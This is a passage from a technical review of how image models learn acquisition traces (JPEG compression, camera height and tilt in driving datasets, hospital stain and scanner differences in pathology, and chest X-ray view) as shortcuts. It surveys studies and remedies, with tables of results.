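A small vision transformer and a ConvNeXt gave consistent results, but the probes' accuracy at predicting metadata had no clear relation to the strength of the association, and the researchers call these results "less conclusive". They consider interference the more important measure, which is reasonable, but the evidence on camera settings therefore concerns whether networks use them and doesn't establish that a stronger association makes a network encode more information about them.

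Choosing photographs by their topic and camera can also affect more than the association between the two. A subset limited to the most common pairings may be less varied, which could by itself make recognition worse. The researchers found that topics common in one subset were generally common in the others, so the mix of topics is probably not the main reason for any drop in recognition. Still, the experiment with JPEG settings is better controlled because it used the same photographs throughout.

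The hypothesis also has to account for self-supervised encoders, which retain some traces even though they train without labels or captions. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that these encoders can use metadata to match two views of the same image, since both views come from the same file. They may retain fewer traces than CLIP because their training usually includes strong random changes to color and sharpness, which make compression a less reliable clue.

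Ramos and colleagues tested this by training a CLIP model on 15 million pictures, with and without such changes. The changes greatly reduced how well probes could identify processing, and had a smaller and less consistent effect on camera settings. They can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP is also trained without them, yet it contains less information about JPEG compression than some other CLIP-type encoders.

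### Removing the traces and what it costs

One remedy is to alter the training images. Stojnić and colleagues randomly changed the images' colors, blurred them and turned some gray. Blurring alone made the network less sensitive to processing, because it removes fine detail, but hardly reduced its sensitivity to camera settings. Combining all three changes made the network less sensitive to both.

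The other remedy is a linear layer that developers can add to a finished encoder without changing the encoder itself. The layer turns the encoder's list of numbers into a new list of the same length. A classifier first learns to predict the JPEG setting from the new list. The layer then learns to keep each new list close to the original, push apart the lists for images with the same setting, and make the classifier give every setting the same probability. The classifier then trains again on the changed lists, and the two take turns ten times.

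The researchers compared the remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet images. The figures for predicting metadata and for recognition are percentages, and those for interference are percentage points:

| Measure | Neither | Changes in training | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting JPEG setting (chance 17) | 37.3 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 24.7 |
| Predicting resizing (chance 33) | 63.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 46.9 |
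| Predicting manufacturer (chance 11) | 23.8 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| Interference from JPEG | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Interference from resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Interference from camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Recognition | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

The linear layer was trained only against JPEG settings, but it also reduced the effects of resizing and camera type. This is useful because developers can recompress images at will but often don't know which camera took them. None of the remedies reduced the probes' accuracy to chance, so some information remained.

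Each remedy lowered recognition here by about one point, and both together lowered it by 1.7, although the paper's summary says that they don't sacrifice performance. That may not be worthwhile for this network, because interference from JPEG was only 2.7 points even under conditions designed to make it large, while the loss of recognition applies to ordinary pictures. CLIP-type encoders have more to gain. Adding the layer to several released encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, left recognition unchanged or improved it slightly.

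The remedies also improved results on some unusual test images. For the ResNet-50, changing its training raised accuracy from 26.4 to 30.0 percent on sketches and from 34.5 to 37.7 percent on artworks and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Some of this gain may come from training on gray pictures rather than from ignoring metadata, since most sketches also lack color. The linear layer is a better test because it trains only against compression. It helped many of the most sensitive encoders but sometimes made less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2, worse.

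If developers know which camera took each picture, they can use a simpler correction. *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification* (2025) deals with systems that recognize the same person in pictures from different cameras. *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification* (2025) describes a method that adjusts each number f in a representation by

(f − m_c) / σ_c,

where m_c and σ_c are the average and standard deviation of that number over all pictures from camera c. Suppose one number averages 5 for a camera at the entrance and 1 for a camera in the parking lot, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. A person with a value of 7 at the entrance and 3 in the parking lot gets an adjusted value of 1 in both places. The correction assumes that the cameras see similar people. If the entrance camera mostly sees staff in uniform, its average includes the uniform, and the adjustment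 removes part of that too.

### Detecting generated images

The same sensitivity can help tell generated images from photographs, since they often differ in fine detail. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) proposed a method that stores a frozen CLIP encoder's embeddings of known photographs and known generated images, then gives a new image the label of its nearest neighbor.

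Stojnić and colleagues applied this method to their ResNet-50 networks. The network trained on original ImageNet pictures averaged 57.3 percent accuracy across 19 sets of images, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They report noticeably better results for the networks trained with JPEG settings tied to classes at p = 50 and 100 percent. This supports the idea that sensitivity to fine detail helps detection, but the network trained on original pictures is too close to guessing to be a usable detector.

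It is less clear that the same thing explains CLIP's success. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) concluded from experiments that the CLIP features used for detection are largely independent of low-level traces. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, found that CLIP's embeddings of human and AI-generated paintings separate even without training for that purpose. They remained separate when the paintings were converted to grayscale and greatly reduced in resolution, which should remove much of the fine detail. But almost invisible changes of at most 5 percent in pixel values could move a painting's embedding far along the directions that separate the two groups. Statistics of image structure at several scales explained only part of the separation, so CLIP probably uses more than compression traces.

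Compression can also make a detector look better than it is. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fake or JPEG?* that detectors trained on GenImage, a large collection of real and generated images, learned differences in compression and image size. The real images in GenImage are JPEGs, and the generated ones are PNGs, which lose no detail when compressed. According to *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), this difference made heavy compression appear to improve one detection method. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a case in which file headers alone were enough to separate the real images from the generated ones.

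*BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) deliberately created the problem by training three CLIP-based detectors on 800 photographs and 800 matching generated images. One detector was trained with random compression in both groups, one with only the photographs compressed, and one with only the generated images compressed. The researchers then compressed test images at various levels and measured how much each detector's score changed on a scale from 0 ("real") to 1 ("generated").

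Compression lowered the scores of the detector trained on compressed photographs by an average of 0.49 for photographs and 0.57 for generated images, so both groups shifted toward "real". It raised the scores of the detector trained on compressed generated images by 0.62 for photographs and 0.25 for generated images. If compression only hid the evidence, both groups' scores should have moved toward the middle, up for photographs and down for generated images. When the detector was trained with random compression in both groups, the scores changed by less than 0.1.

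Accuracy can hide this kind of bias. Ricker and colleagues found that compression shifted the scores of AIDE, a published detector, toward "real" but raised its accuracy on one pair of datasets. This can happen when a detector wrongly flags many photographs as fake, because a shift toward "real" corrects those errors. None of the six published detectors they tested was completely unbiased across compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to gray.

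The advantage of sensitive encoders in detection may therefore partly come from differences in how the test images were stored. Ricker and colleagues note that other researchers found such differences in ForenSynths, another popular collection for training and testing detectors. Recompressing all the images the same way before the test would make their final compression match, but traces of earlier compression could remain. Starting from uncompressed photographs avoids that problem. If the more sensitive encoders still did better, their advantage would have to come from something other than JPEG.

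Generated images may contain traces of photographic processing. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures from Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG setting. Probes could still identify JPEG settings from its representation 29.9 percent of the time. Interference from JPEG was 2.0 points, close to the 2.7 points for the network trained on photographs. They suggest that the generator had learned to imitate the traces that go with each kind of subject. Uniform compression could also explain the result, because training that never shows a network the same class at different settings does not teach it to ignore them. Training on the same generated pictures with random compression would help distinguish between these explanations.

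## Camera height and angle in driving datasets

A model that estimates distance can learn a method that depends on the camera's height above the road. Compression traces, by contrast, contain nothing a model needs to recognize a dog.

Driving datasets usually come from vehicles with cameras in fixed positions. *GenDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2023) lists the front camera's height as 1.65 m in KITTI, 1.51 m in nuScenes and 2.12 m in Waymo's dataset. A model trained on one of these can treat the height as a constant, and tests on images from the same vehicles won't reveal this. The problem appears when someone uses the model on a truck or a small delivery robot, where the camera is at a different height.

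### Two ways to read distance from one image

Apparent size is one cue to distance. If an object of height S looks s pixels tall, its distance is Z = f·S / s, where f is the focal length in pixels, a measure of how strongly the camera magnifies. To use this cue, a model needs the real height of such objects.

The other cue is the place where the object touches the ground. For a level camera above flat ground, nearer points on the ground appear further below the horizon. The line of sight from the camera to a car's tires drops by the camera's height h over the distance Z. In the image, it ends d pixels below the horizon. The two triangles have the same shape, so d/f = h/Z, and therefore

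Z = f·h / d.

This works for any object that stands on the ground, including unfamiliar ones, but it depends on the camera's height and the position of the horizon.

Suppose the focal length f is 720 pixels, the camera height h is 1.65 m, and an object meets the road d = 60 pixels below the horizon. Its distance is 720 × 1.65 / 60 = 19.8 m. If the camera is 0.76 m higher, the same point appears 720 × 2.41 / 19.8, or about 88, pixels below the horizon. A model that still uses 1.65 m would estimate the distance as about 13.6 m, and would place everything on the road 32 percent too close. At 19.8 m, a car 1.5 m tall is about 55 pixels tall in the image from either camera height, so a model that relied on size would still get the distance right.

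An error in camera height changes all distance estimates by the same percentage, while an error in tilt affects the estimates for distant objects most. If the camera tilts down by one degree, the scene moves up in the image by about 13 pixels. The contact point is then only 47 pixels below the old position of the horizon, and a model that assumes the horizon hasn't moved estimates a distance of 25 m instead of 19.8 m. For an object 60 m away, the same tilt produces an estimate of 164 m.

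### What MonoDepth relied on

In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) examined which depth cue MonoDepth, a network trained on KITTI, uses. They pasted objects, mostly cars, from KITTI images into others at plausible places, such as an empty lane. They then made three sets of images imitating distances of up to three times the original. In the first, they shrank the car and moved the point where it meets the road toward the horizon, as happens when a real car is further away. In the second they only moved the car, and in the third they only shrank it.

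When both vertical position and size changed, MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the correct distance. When only the position changed, the estimates were slightly too large and varied more. When only the size changed, the estimated distance didn't change. The network therefore relied mainly on vertical position, although the greater variation suggests that size had some influence.

The researchers also tested whether MonoDepth corrects for camera tilt. They calculated the horizon's position from the network's depth estimates for the road. This estimated horizon should move as far as the real one if the network fully corrects for tilt, and not at all if it makes no correction. In ordinary KITTI images, where slopes and the car's suspension shift the horizon by up to about 10 pixels, the estimated horizon moved 0.60 pixels for every pixel the real one moved. When the researchers cropped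 images at different heights to imitate tilts of two to three degrees, it moved 0.71 pixels for every pixel. The network corrected for only part of the tilt, so its distance estimates for obstacles changed. If it corrected 71 percent of the one-degree tilt in the example, it would place the object at about 21 m instead of 25 m.

Relying on the contact point also affected which objects MonoDepth could detect. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the depth map showed flat road in their place. When they added a dark shadow under each object, like the one under nearly every car in KITTI, the network detected the dog and the part of the fridge below the gap between its doors.

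Van Dijk and de Croon caution that they tested one network trained on one dataset, and they didn't vary the camera's height. Koledić and colleagues varied it in a driving simulator. They trained an ordinary network on images from a camera at 1.5 m and tested it at heights from 1.0 to 2.2 m. Its estimates were off by an average of 22.4 percent of the true distance. The same kind of network trained on images from that whole range of heights had an average error of only 4.2 percent, even though it wasn't given the camera heights. Both networks had the same design, so the fixed height in the training data caused most of the first network's error.

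Current vision-language models also rely on vertical position to judge distance. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) tested 11 models on which of two objects was closer to the camera, using rendered scenes in which distance, apparent size and vertical position could be set separately. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.4 percent of the time when size and position both pointed to the closer object, but only 42.8 percent when position pointed to the wrong one. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, accuracy fell from 98.6 to 7.4 percent. Misleading position lowered accuracy more than misleading size did in 8 of the 11 models.

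Models may learn to treat lower objects as closer because this is often true in ordinary photographs. In the real photographs Zou and Marttinen examined, the lower object was closer in 76.3 percent of pairs with a clear difference in position, while the larger object was closer in 58.1 percent of pairs with a clear difference in size. They note that this doesn't establish the cause of the models' preference. Misleading position reduced accuracy less in real photographs, where Qwen's fell from 89.2 to 75.0 percent.

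On the rendered scenes with misleading position, Qwen encoded which of two objects was closer but did not make full use of this information in its answers. A linear probe on the representations of the two objects identified the closer one 99.0 percent of the time, and strengthening this signal inside the model raised the accuracy of its answers from 42.8 to 71.4 percent.

### Detecting cars from a higher or lower camera

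Distance errors matter in driving because many systems place a three-dimensional box around each vehicle. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained GUP Net, a detector that predicts these boxes, on simulated images from a camera at car height. They then tested it with the camera up to 0.70 m lower, as on a small robot, and up to 0.76 m higher, as on a truck. They used a simulator because almost no real dataset contains images from several heights.

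Raising the camera by 0.76 m cut average precision from 76.5 to 41.0 percent at a three-dimensional overlap threshold of 0.5, and from 53.8 to 7.2 percent at the stricter threshold of 0.7. A detector trained at the new height reached 62.3 percent, so the view from there isn't inherently harder.

GUP Net's errors at the greater camera height came mainly from its distance estimates. Replacing them with the true distances raised strict precision from 7.2 to 39.0 percent. Correcting only the sideways position raised it to 12.7 percent, and correcting only the vertical position to 10.7 percent.

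On average, GUP Net placed vehicles 0.63 m too close. This is much less than the 6 m in the worked example, so the detector can't simply be applying the ground formula with the old height. The average excludes boxes that matched no object well in the image, and errors in opposite directions cancel. Even so, a 4 m long box that is perfect except for being 0.63 m too close has an overlap of 3.37 / 4.63 = 0.73 with the true box, which leaves little room for any other error at the strict threshold.

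### Why averaging two distance estimates helps

GUP Net estimates distance by regression, learning to output it directly. Kumar and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which an object seems closer the lower its center is in the image. Raising the camera by ΔH moves an object down in the image by f·ΔH / Z pixels, or 28 pixels in the example, so the estimated distance becomes too short. Lowering the camera makes it too long.

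Another version of the model finds the contact point and converts it to a distance using the camera's true height. It made errors in the opposite direction, placing vehicles an average of 0.55 m too far away when the camera was higher.

The ground formula itself doesn't explain this error. With the correct height and contact point, it again gives 720 × 2.41 / 87.6 = 19.8 m. Kumar and colleagues' proof that the method overestimates distance leaves out the contact point's movement in the image, on the grounds that the change in height is small compared with the distance. In the example, that movement accounts for 28 of the 88 pixels, and leaving it out gives 28.9 m, an error of 9 m. The much smaller measured error suggests that the network accounts for most but not all of the movement. If it placed the contact point at 85 pixels instead of 88, for instance, the estimate would be 20.4 m.

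CHARM3R averages the two estimates inside the network. Errors of −0.63 and +0.55 m average to −0.04 m, and the combined system's measured error was about 0.02 m. These are the precision scores at the strict threshold, in percent:

| Distance estimate | 0.70 m lower | Training height | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression only | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 |
| Ground only | 1.0 | 26.6 | 5.4 |
| Average with learned weights | 8.3 | 56.5 | 9.5 |
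| Simple average (CHARM3R) | 19.5 | 55.7 | 27.3 |
| Regression, trained at the test height | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 |

Letting the network learn how to weight the regression and ground estimates worked best at the training height but hardly helped at other heights. Regression is much more accurate at the training height, so using the ground estimate does little to reduce the training error, whereas the simple average always includes both.

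CHARM3R still scores far below detectors trained at the new heights. Averaging removes the error that vehicles share, but it doesn't make each estimate accurate. Beyond 30 m, precision was close to zero with or without averaging. The method also assumes flat ground, and the main results come from a simulator.

In a test on real images, Kumar and colleagues trained detectors on nuScenes and tested them on CODa, a dataset recorded by a robot on a university campus with its camera at 0.75 m. Precision for cars was 0.02 percent without CHARM3R and 0.30 percent with it, compared with 28.6 percent for a detector trained on CODa. They attribute the low scores to differences between the datasets other than camera height, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of height.

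### Supplying the camera's height and angle

Developers can also give a network the camera's settings as an input, as SDXL's developers did with crop coordinates. GenDepth uses the camera's height, tilt and focal length to calculate the distance at which each pixel's line of sight would meet flat ground. The network receives this map of distances along with the image.

Koledić and colleagues trained it on simulated images from many camera positions and on real images from KITTI's single position. They then tested several versions on DDAD, a driving dataset that the network had not seen. The errors are averages, as a percentage of the true distance:

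| Training images | Camera settings supplied | Error |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | No | 31.0 |
| Simulated | No | 40.0 |
| Simulated | Yes | 18.2 |
| Simulated and KITTI | Yes | 26.6 |
| Simulated and KITTI, with alignment | Yes | 12.5 |

Adding real images made the network worse at first. The researchers think this happened because every KITTI image had the same camera settings, so the settings gave the network no new information about real scenes. In their account, the network learned to ignore the settings whenever an image looked real and to treat the image as if KITTI's camera had taken it.

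Alignment solved this problem. A second network is trained to tell from the first network's representation whether an image is real or simulated, and the first network is trained to make that impossible. The first network then can't ignore the camera settings only when an image is real. A further adjustment reduced the error to 12.1 percent.

DDAD's camera is only 9 cm lower than KITTI's, so its results mostly reflect differences in tilt, focal length and image size. Waymo's dataset is a better test of height, because its camera is 46 cm higher than KITTI's. On Waymo, GenDepth's error was 15.4 percent, while three networks trained only on KITTI had errors of 34 to 40 percent. The datasets also differ in focal length, so height accounts for only part of this gap.

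*GVDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2024), a later system from the same group, needs no simulated images. Its network predicts where in the image the ground directly below each point would appear, and the ground formula converts this position to a distance using the camera's known height and tilt. The network also estimates distance from size, and gives more weight to the estimate with the lower predicted uncertainty. Random cropping and resizing during training imitate other cameras, so the network can't treat the camera settings as constant.

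When Koledić and colleagues trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, an ordinary network had an error of 31.6 percent. Using size with a correction for focal length reduced the error to 19.1 percent, using position reduced it to 13.4 percent, and combining the two reduced it to 14.3 percent. Position usually transferred better than size between datasets, but from DDAD to KITTI the error was 22.2 percent with position and 12.5 percent with size. Position causes problems when the camera's height is a hidden constant, but it is often the more reliable cue once a developer supplies the height. This requires accurate measurements, and Koledić and colleagues had to calibrate the camera heights and tilts themselves because the datasets' own values were sometimes missing or wrong.

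### Camera settings in current models

Recent general-purpose models account for focal length more than for camera height. According to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), some convert every image to look as if it came from one standard camera, while others predict the focal length from the image. *FoundationGeo* (2026) reports that estimates in meters still lag far behind estimates of relative distance, and that training on rendered images with many focal lengths makes a model more robust.

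Camera height still affects current models, at least outside the usual range. *AerialMetric* (2026) found that two of them, MoGe2 and UniDepthV2, became much less accurate when a drone's camera rose from 80 to 120 m. Those heights are far above any car or truck, so the result can't show how large the error would be on the road.

A camera setting supplied to a model also has to be accurate. In *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection*, Zhang, Kumar and Liu (2026) built a detector that receives the focal length. On images with a focal length of 750 pixels, an error of 15 pixels (2 percent) in the supplied value lowered precision from 24.1 to 19.0 percent. The detector uses written descriptions of how each focal length changes an image, which CLIP's text encoder turns into numbers. Replacing the encoded descriptions with the raw focal length lowered precision on ordinary KITTI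 images from 24.4 to 22.2 percent.

A network can make larger errors even when it is given the correct camera settings, if it has seen only one set of them. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) covers systems that plan a car's path directly from camera images. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues trained these systems on nuScenes and tested them on versions of its images rendered from other camera positions. The path planned by an existing system, World4Drive, was off by 0.48 m with the original cameras, 1.06 m with cameras 1 m higher and 5.01 m with cameras 0.7 m lower. Adding information from Depth Anything 3, a large depth model that takes camera settings as input, reduced the error to 0.63 m with the higher cameras and 0.90 m with the lower ones.

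When the cameras moved 1 m along the length of the car, however, the improved system's error was 6.61 m, even though it received the correct camera positions. The error fell to 0.51 m when the researchers instead gave it the positions from training, which were now wrong. The unfamiliar position values had disrupted the planner more than the change in the images. VR-Drive, which was trained on rendered views from many camera positions, kept its error at or below 0.72 m in all of these tests.

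These path errors are only a rough guide to how well a system judges distance. On the same test, a planner that used the car's own motion and no camera images had an error of 0.29 m, lower than that of any system that used cameras.

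## Hospital equipment and procedures in medical image models

Hospital equipment and procedures often vary with the diagnosis, so they can help a model predict the label. For example, a cancer center may contribute mostly images of malignant tissue to a dataset, and hospital staff bring a portable X-ray machine to patients who are too ill to stand. In a driving dataset, by contrast, the camera usually stays at one height, so the height can't help a model tell a car from a pedestrian.

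### How a laboratory marks a tissue slide

To diagnose cancer, pathologists examine thin slices of tissue under a microscope or as scanned images. On most slides, the dye hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and a second dye, eosin, turns the rest pink. The colors vary between laboratories. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) describes models' sensitivity to this variation as a major barrier to using them in practice. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) also lists differences in how doctors take the biopsy, how technicians prepare and cut the tissue, and which scanner they use.

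Developers usually build pathology models on a large encoder trained on unlabeled pieces of slides, called patches. Kömen and colleagues point out that this training encourages the encoder to capture any difference between images, including technical ones.

The slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a widely used public collection, come from more than 140 institutions, and each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model that recognizes a site by its stain and scanner can therefore use that as a shortcut to narrow down the type of cancer without examining the cells.

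### The robustness index

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) asked whether the patches closest to each other in an encoder's representation share a cancer type or a hospital. Their robustness index is

R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ),

where i runs over all patches and j over the k nearest neighbors of patch i. The letter y stands for the cancer type and c for the hospital, and 1(·) is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The researchers used k = 50. A value above 1 means that neighbors share a cancer type more often than a hospital.

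Suppose a patch of breast cancer from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbors:

| | From hospital A | From other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3 | 2 |
| Other cancers | 4 | 1 |

Five of the patch's neighbors share its cancer type and seven share its hospital, so this patch alone would give an index of 5/7, or about 0.71. The actual index sums each count over all patches before dividing.

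The evaluation used 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five hospitals or other tissue suppliers. The groups by cancer type happen to be the same sizes as the groups by hospital, so an encoder with random neighbors would also score about 1 on the index. Interpreting the index therefore also requires knowing how well the encoder recognizes cancer.

Of the ten encoders, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Linear classifiers trained on the encoders' representations identified the hospital 93 to 99 percent of the time and the cancer type at most 83 percent of the time. Phikon-v2 had the highest accuracy on both tasks. De Jong and colleagues therefore question whether high accuracy on cancer types depends partly on recognizing the hospital. If it does, that accuracy might not carry over to a new hospital.

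They also examined the errors of a nearest-neighbor classifier. For breast and colon cancer, the dataset has slides from all five hospitals. If the hospital didn't matter, about a fifth of the neighbors responsible for a wrong answer would come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest such neighbors did. This is stronger evidence of harm than the classifiers' ability to identify the hospital, because it connects the hospital to particular mistakes. It applies most directly to classifiers that rely on neighbors, although a linear classifier also tended to fail on the same patches.

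### Results from 34 medical centers

Kömen and colleagues built a larger benchmark, PathoROB. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, the benchmark contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centers and covers 28 biological classes.

PathoROB uses a different version of the index. Neighbors that share both the class and the hospital count on both sides of the original ratio and pull it toward 1, so the new version leaves them out:

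robustness index = SO / (SO + OS).

SO is the number of neighbors with the same class from another hospital, and OS is the number of neighbors with another class from the same hospital. The patch in the example has SO = 2 and OS = 4, so its index is 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33. This index runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two kinds of neighbor are equally common. Its values aren't comparable with those of the original index.

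*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, cites PathoROB scores between 0.463 and 0.877 for 20 encoders. Encoders trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). According to BIFOLD, linear probes could identify the hospital with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. One model confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

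The researchers also tried to reduce the problem without retraining the encoders. Stain normalization adjusts each image's colors toward a common standard, and batch correction adjusts the representations to remove differences between hospitals. These methods made hospital-related errors less likely but did not eliminate them.

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) found that PathoROB's index can depend on a small part of the data. On Camelyon, a set of lymph node patches, only 10 to 46 percent of the patches contributed to an encoder's score. The index uses each patch's 11 nearest neighbors on this dataset, but these usually share both the patch's class and its hospital, and such neighbors don't count. The nearest neighbor that did count was typically about the 149th.

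Their alternative searches outward from each patch until it finds five neighbors of each kind, then compares the average distances. The margin is positive if the neighbors with the same biology from other hospitals are closer. With Virchow2, 12.9 percent of patches had a margin of zero or less, compared with 99.3 percent with Hibou-L. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly distinguish the two models, since a nearest-neighbor classifier could tell tumor from normal tissue with 98.8 percent accuracy using Virchow2 and 97.1 percent using Hibou-L.

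The new measure ranked the encoders in nearly the same order as PathoROB's index, so the criticism matters more for finding vulnerable patches than for choosing an encoder. Grisi and colleagues also found that encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy when a classifier could learn a shortcut, which suggests the measure is relevant to how models behave.

A version of DINOv2 trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.56 on PathoROB's robustness index for Camelyon, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders, but it was slightly worse than all of them at recognizing tumors. Training on pathology slides can apparently make an encoder both better at recognizing disease and more sensitive to where a slide came from.

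Models did better in some controlled tests. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumors, deliberately varying the stains and scanners. It describes the robustness of some models as encouraging, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. A change of scanner may do much less harm when it is unrelated to the diagnosis than when it is tied to it, as JPEG compression was in the experiments above.

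### Fine-tuning on matched scans

If technicians scan the same slide on two machines, any difference between the images comes from the machines. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses this idea in a method called SPECTRA. SPECTRA's training images come from PLISM, a dataset of 46 tissue types prepared with 13 staining procedures and scanned on seven machines. The training uses images from ten of the procedures and five of the machines.

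In each training step, the encoder receives image patches from the same 900 places in the tissue under two combinations of stain and scanner. For each patch from the first combination, it learns to pick out the matching patch among the 900 from the second. Stain and scanner can't help it find the match because they are the same for all 900 candidates. Training changes only small added components, which total less than 5 percent of the encoder's size.

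Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, also fine-tuned ten encoders. The SPECTRA study notes that, as of September 2026, they had not disclosed their training data or method, so it isn't clear whether they used matched scans. Both studies report PathoROB's index for these encoders:

| Encoder | Before | After SPECTRA | After Filiot and colleagues' method |
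|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Across the seven encoders in the SPECTRA study, the gains ranged from 0.048 to 0.366, but these figures are probably somewhat too high because the researchers used PathoROB to decide which stage of training to keep. In Filiot and colleagues' study, the average rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Filiot and colleagues also grouped the Camelyon patches by their Phikon-v2 representations. Before fine-tuning, the groups partly matched the hospitals and didn't match tumor status at all. Afterward, they matched tumor status fairly well and the hospitals hardly at all, even though none of these hospitals had supplied data for the fine-tuning.

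Neither study measured the effect on patients' diagnoses. The SPECTRA study says its tests concern the encoders' representations and the simple classifiers built on them, not diagnostic accuracy. On PathoROB, the accuracy of nearest-neighbor classifiers changed by between −0.5 and +0.3 percentage points. On 38 whole-slide classification tasks, average performance improved for all seven encoders.

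The clearest loss was on TCGA-uniform, a set of patches from TCGA. Scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. The fine-tuned encoders may have lost useful biological information, or they may have stopped using hospital traces that help within TCGA. The study can't show which. Testing the encoders on the same cancer types in slides from hospitals outside TCGA would help separate the two explanations, because TCGA's hospital traces should be of little use there.

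De Jong and colleagues had warned that removing hospital information from an encoder after training would probably also remove some biological information, since hospitals treat different patients. SPECTRA's training has a related risk because its patches with different stains come from neighboring slices of tissue. These slices don't contain exactly the same cells, so the encoder may learn to ignore some real differences between them.

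SPECTRA also worsened average calibration for four of the seven encoders. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80 percent of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence are correct. Calibration matters in medicine because doctors may act on a score only when it passes a threshold. Thiringer and colleagues, cited in the study, scanned the same slides on different machines and found that calibration could shift even when a model ranked the cases about equally well.

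Filiot and colleagues report "no observed trade-off" between robustness and performance, which describes the overall results, but some individual scores fell. The average score of linear classifiers on patches dropped from 86.3 to 85.5 for UNI2-h and from 83.5 to 82.4 for H0-mini.

### Standing and bedside X-rays

The direction in which X-rays pass through the chest can depend on the patient's condition as well as the institution. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, and the X-rays enter through the back. Radiologists call this a posterior-anterior (PA) view. For a patient in bed, staff usually place the detector behind the back, and the X-rays enter through the chest, giving an anterior-posterior (AP) view.

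The heart often looks larger in a bedside chest X-ray than in a standing one. X-rays spread out from a small source, so an organ further from the detector casts a larger shadow. If the source is D centimeters from the detector and the organ is d centimeters from it, the shadow is D/(D − d) times as wide as the organ. In a standing view with D = 180 and d = 6, a heart 12 cm wide casts a shadow 12.4 cm wide. At the bedside, the source is often closer to the detector, and the heart, which lies toward the front of the chest, is further from it. With D = 100 and d = 14, the same heart casts a shadow 14 cm wide. An enlarged heart can be a sign of disease, but here the heart itself hasn't changed size.

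Very ill patients may also be unable to sit straight or breathe in deeply. *The impact of technical factors on the chest radiographic findings* examined 100 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, taken in the spring of 2020. Only eight were PA views of patients standing, 62 were AP views of patients sitting up, and 29 were AP views of patients lying down. In 41 of the X-rays, the patient's shallow breath hid the lower parts of the lungs, and in 80 the patient was turned slightly to one side.

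A model trained on a mixture of views can therefore learn that a bedside image suggests illness. This is often true, but it doesn't help distinguish one bedside patient from another, and it may make the model less likely to detect disease in a patient who can stand. Models can also use the hospital as a cue. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, cites work by Zech and colleagues in which models predicted pneumonia by learning where the X-ray had come from.

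### Acquisition settings and missed diagnoses

Models also miss disease more often in some groups of patients. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large public collections and measured how often they labeled ill patients as having no disease. In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three with records of race, the models made this error more often for Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid insurance.

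The models made the opposite error, reporting disease in a healthy patient, less often for the same groups. They therefore leaned toward calling patients in these groups healthy, rather than simply being less accurate for them. The researchers caution that the labels came from clinical records and may already reflect diagnoses that doctors missed.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) connected such errors to how hospitals take the x-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites it for the finding that technical settings such as the view contribute strongly to a model's ability to recognize race. Lotter also found that adjusting for these settings reduced the difference in missed diagnoses.

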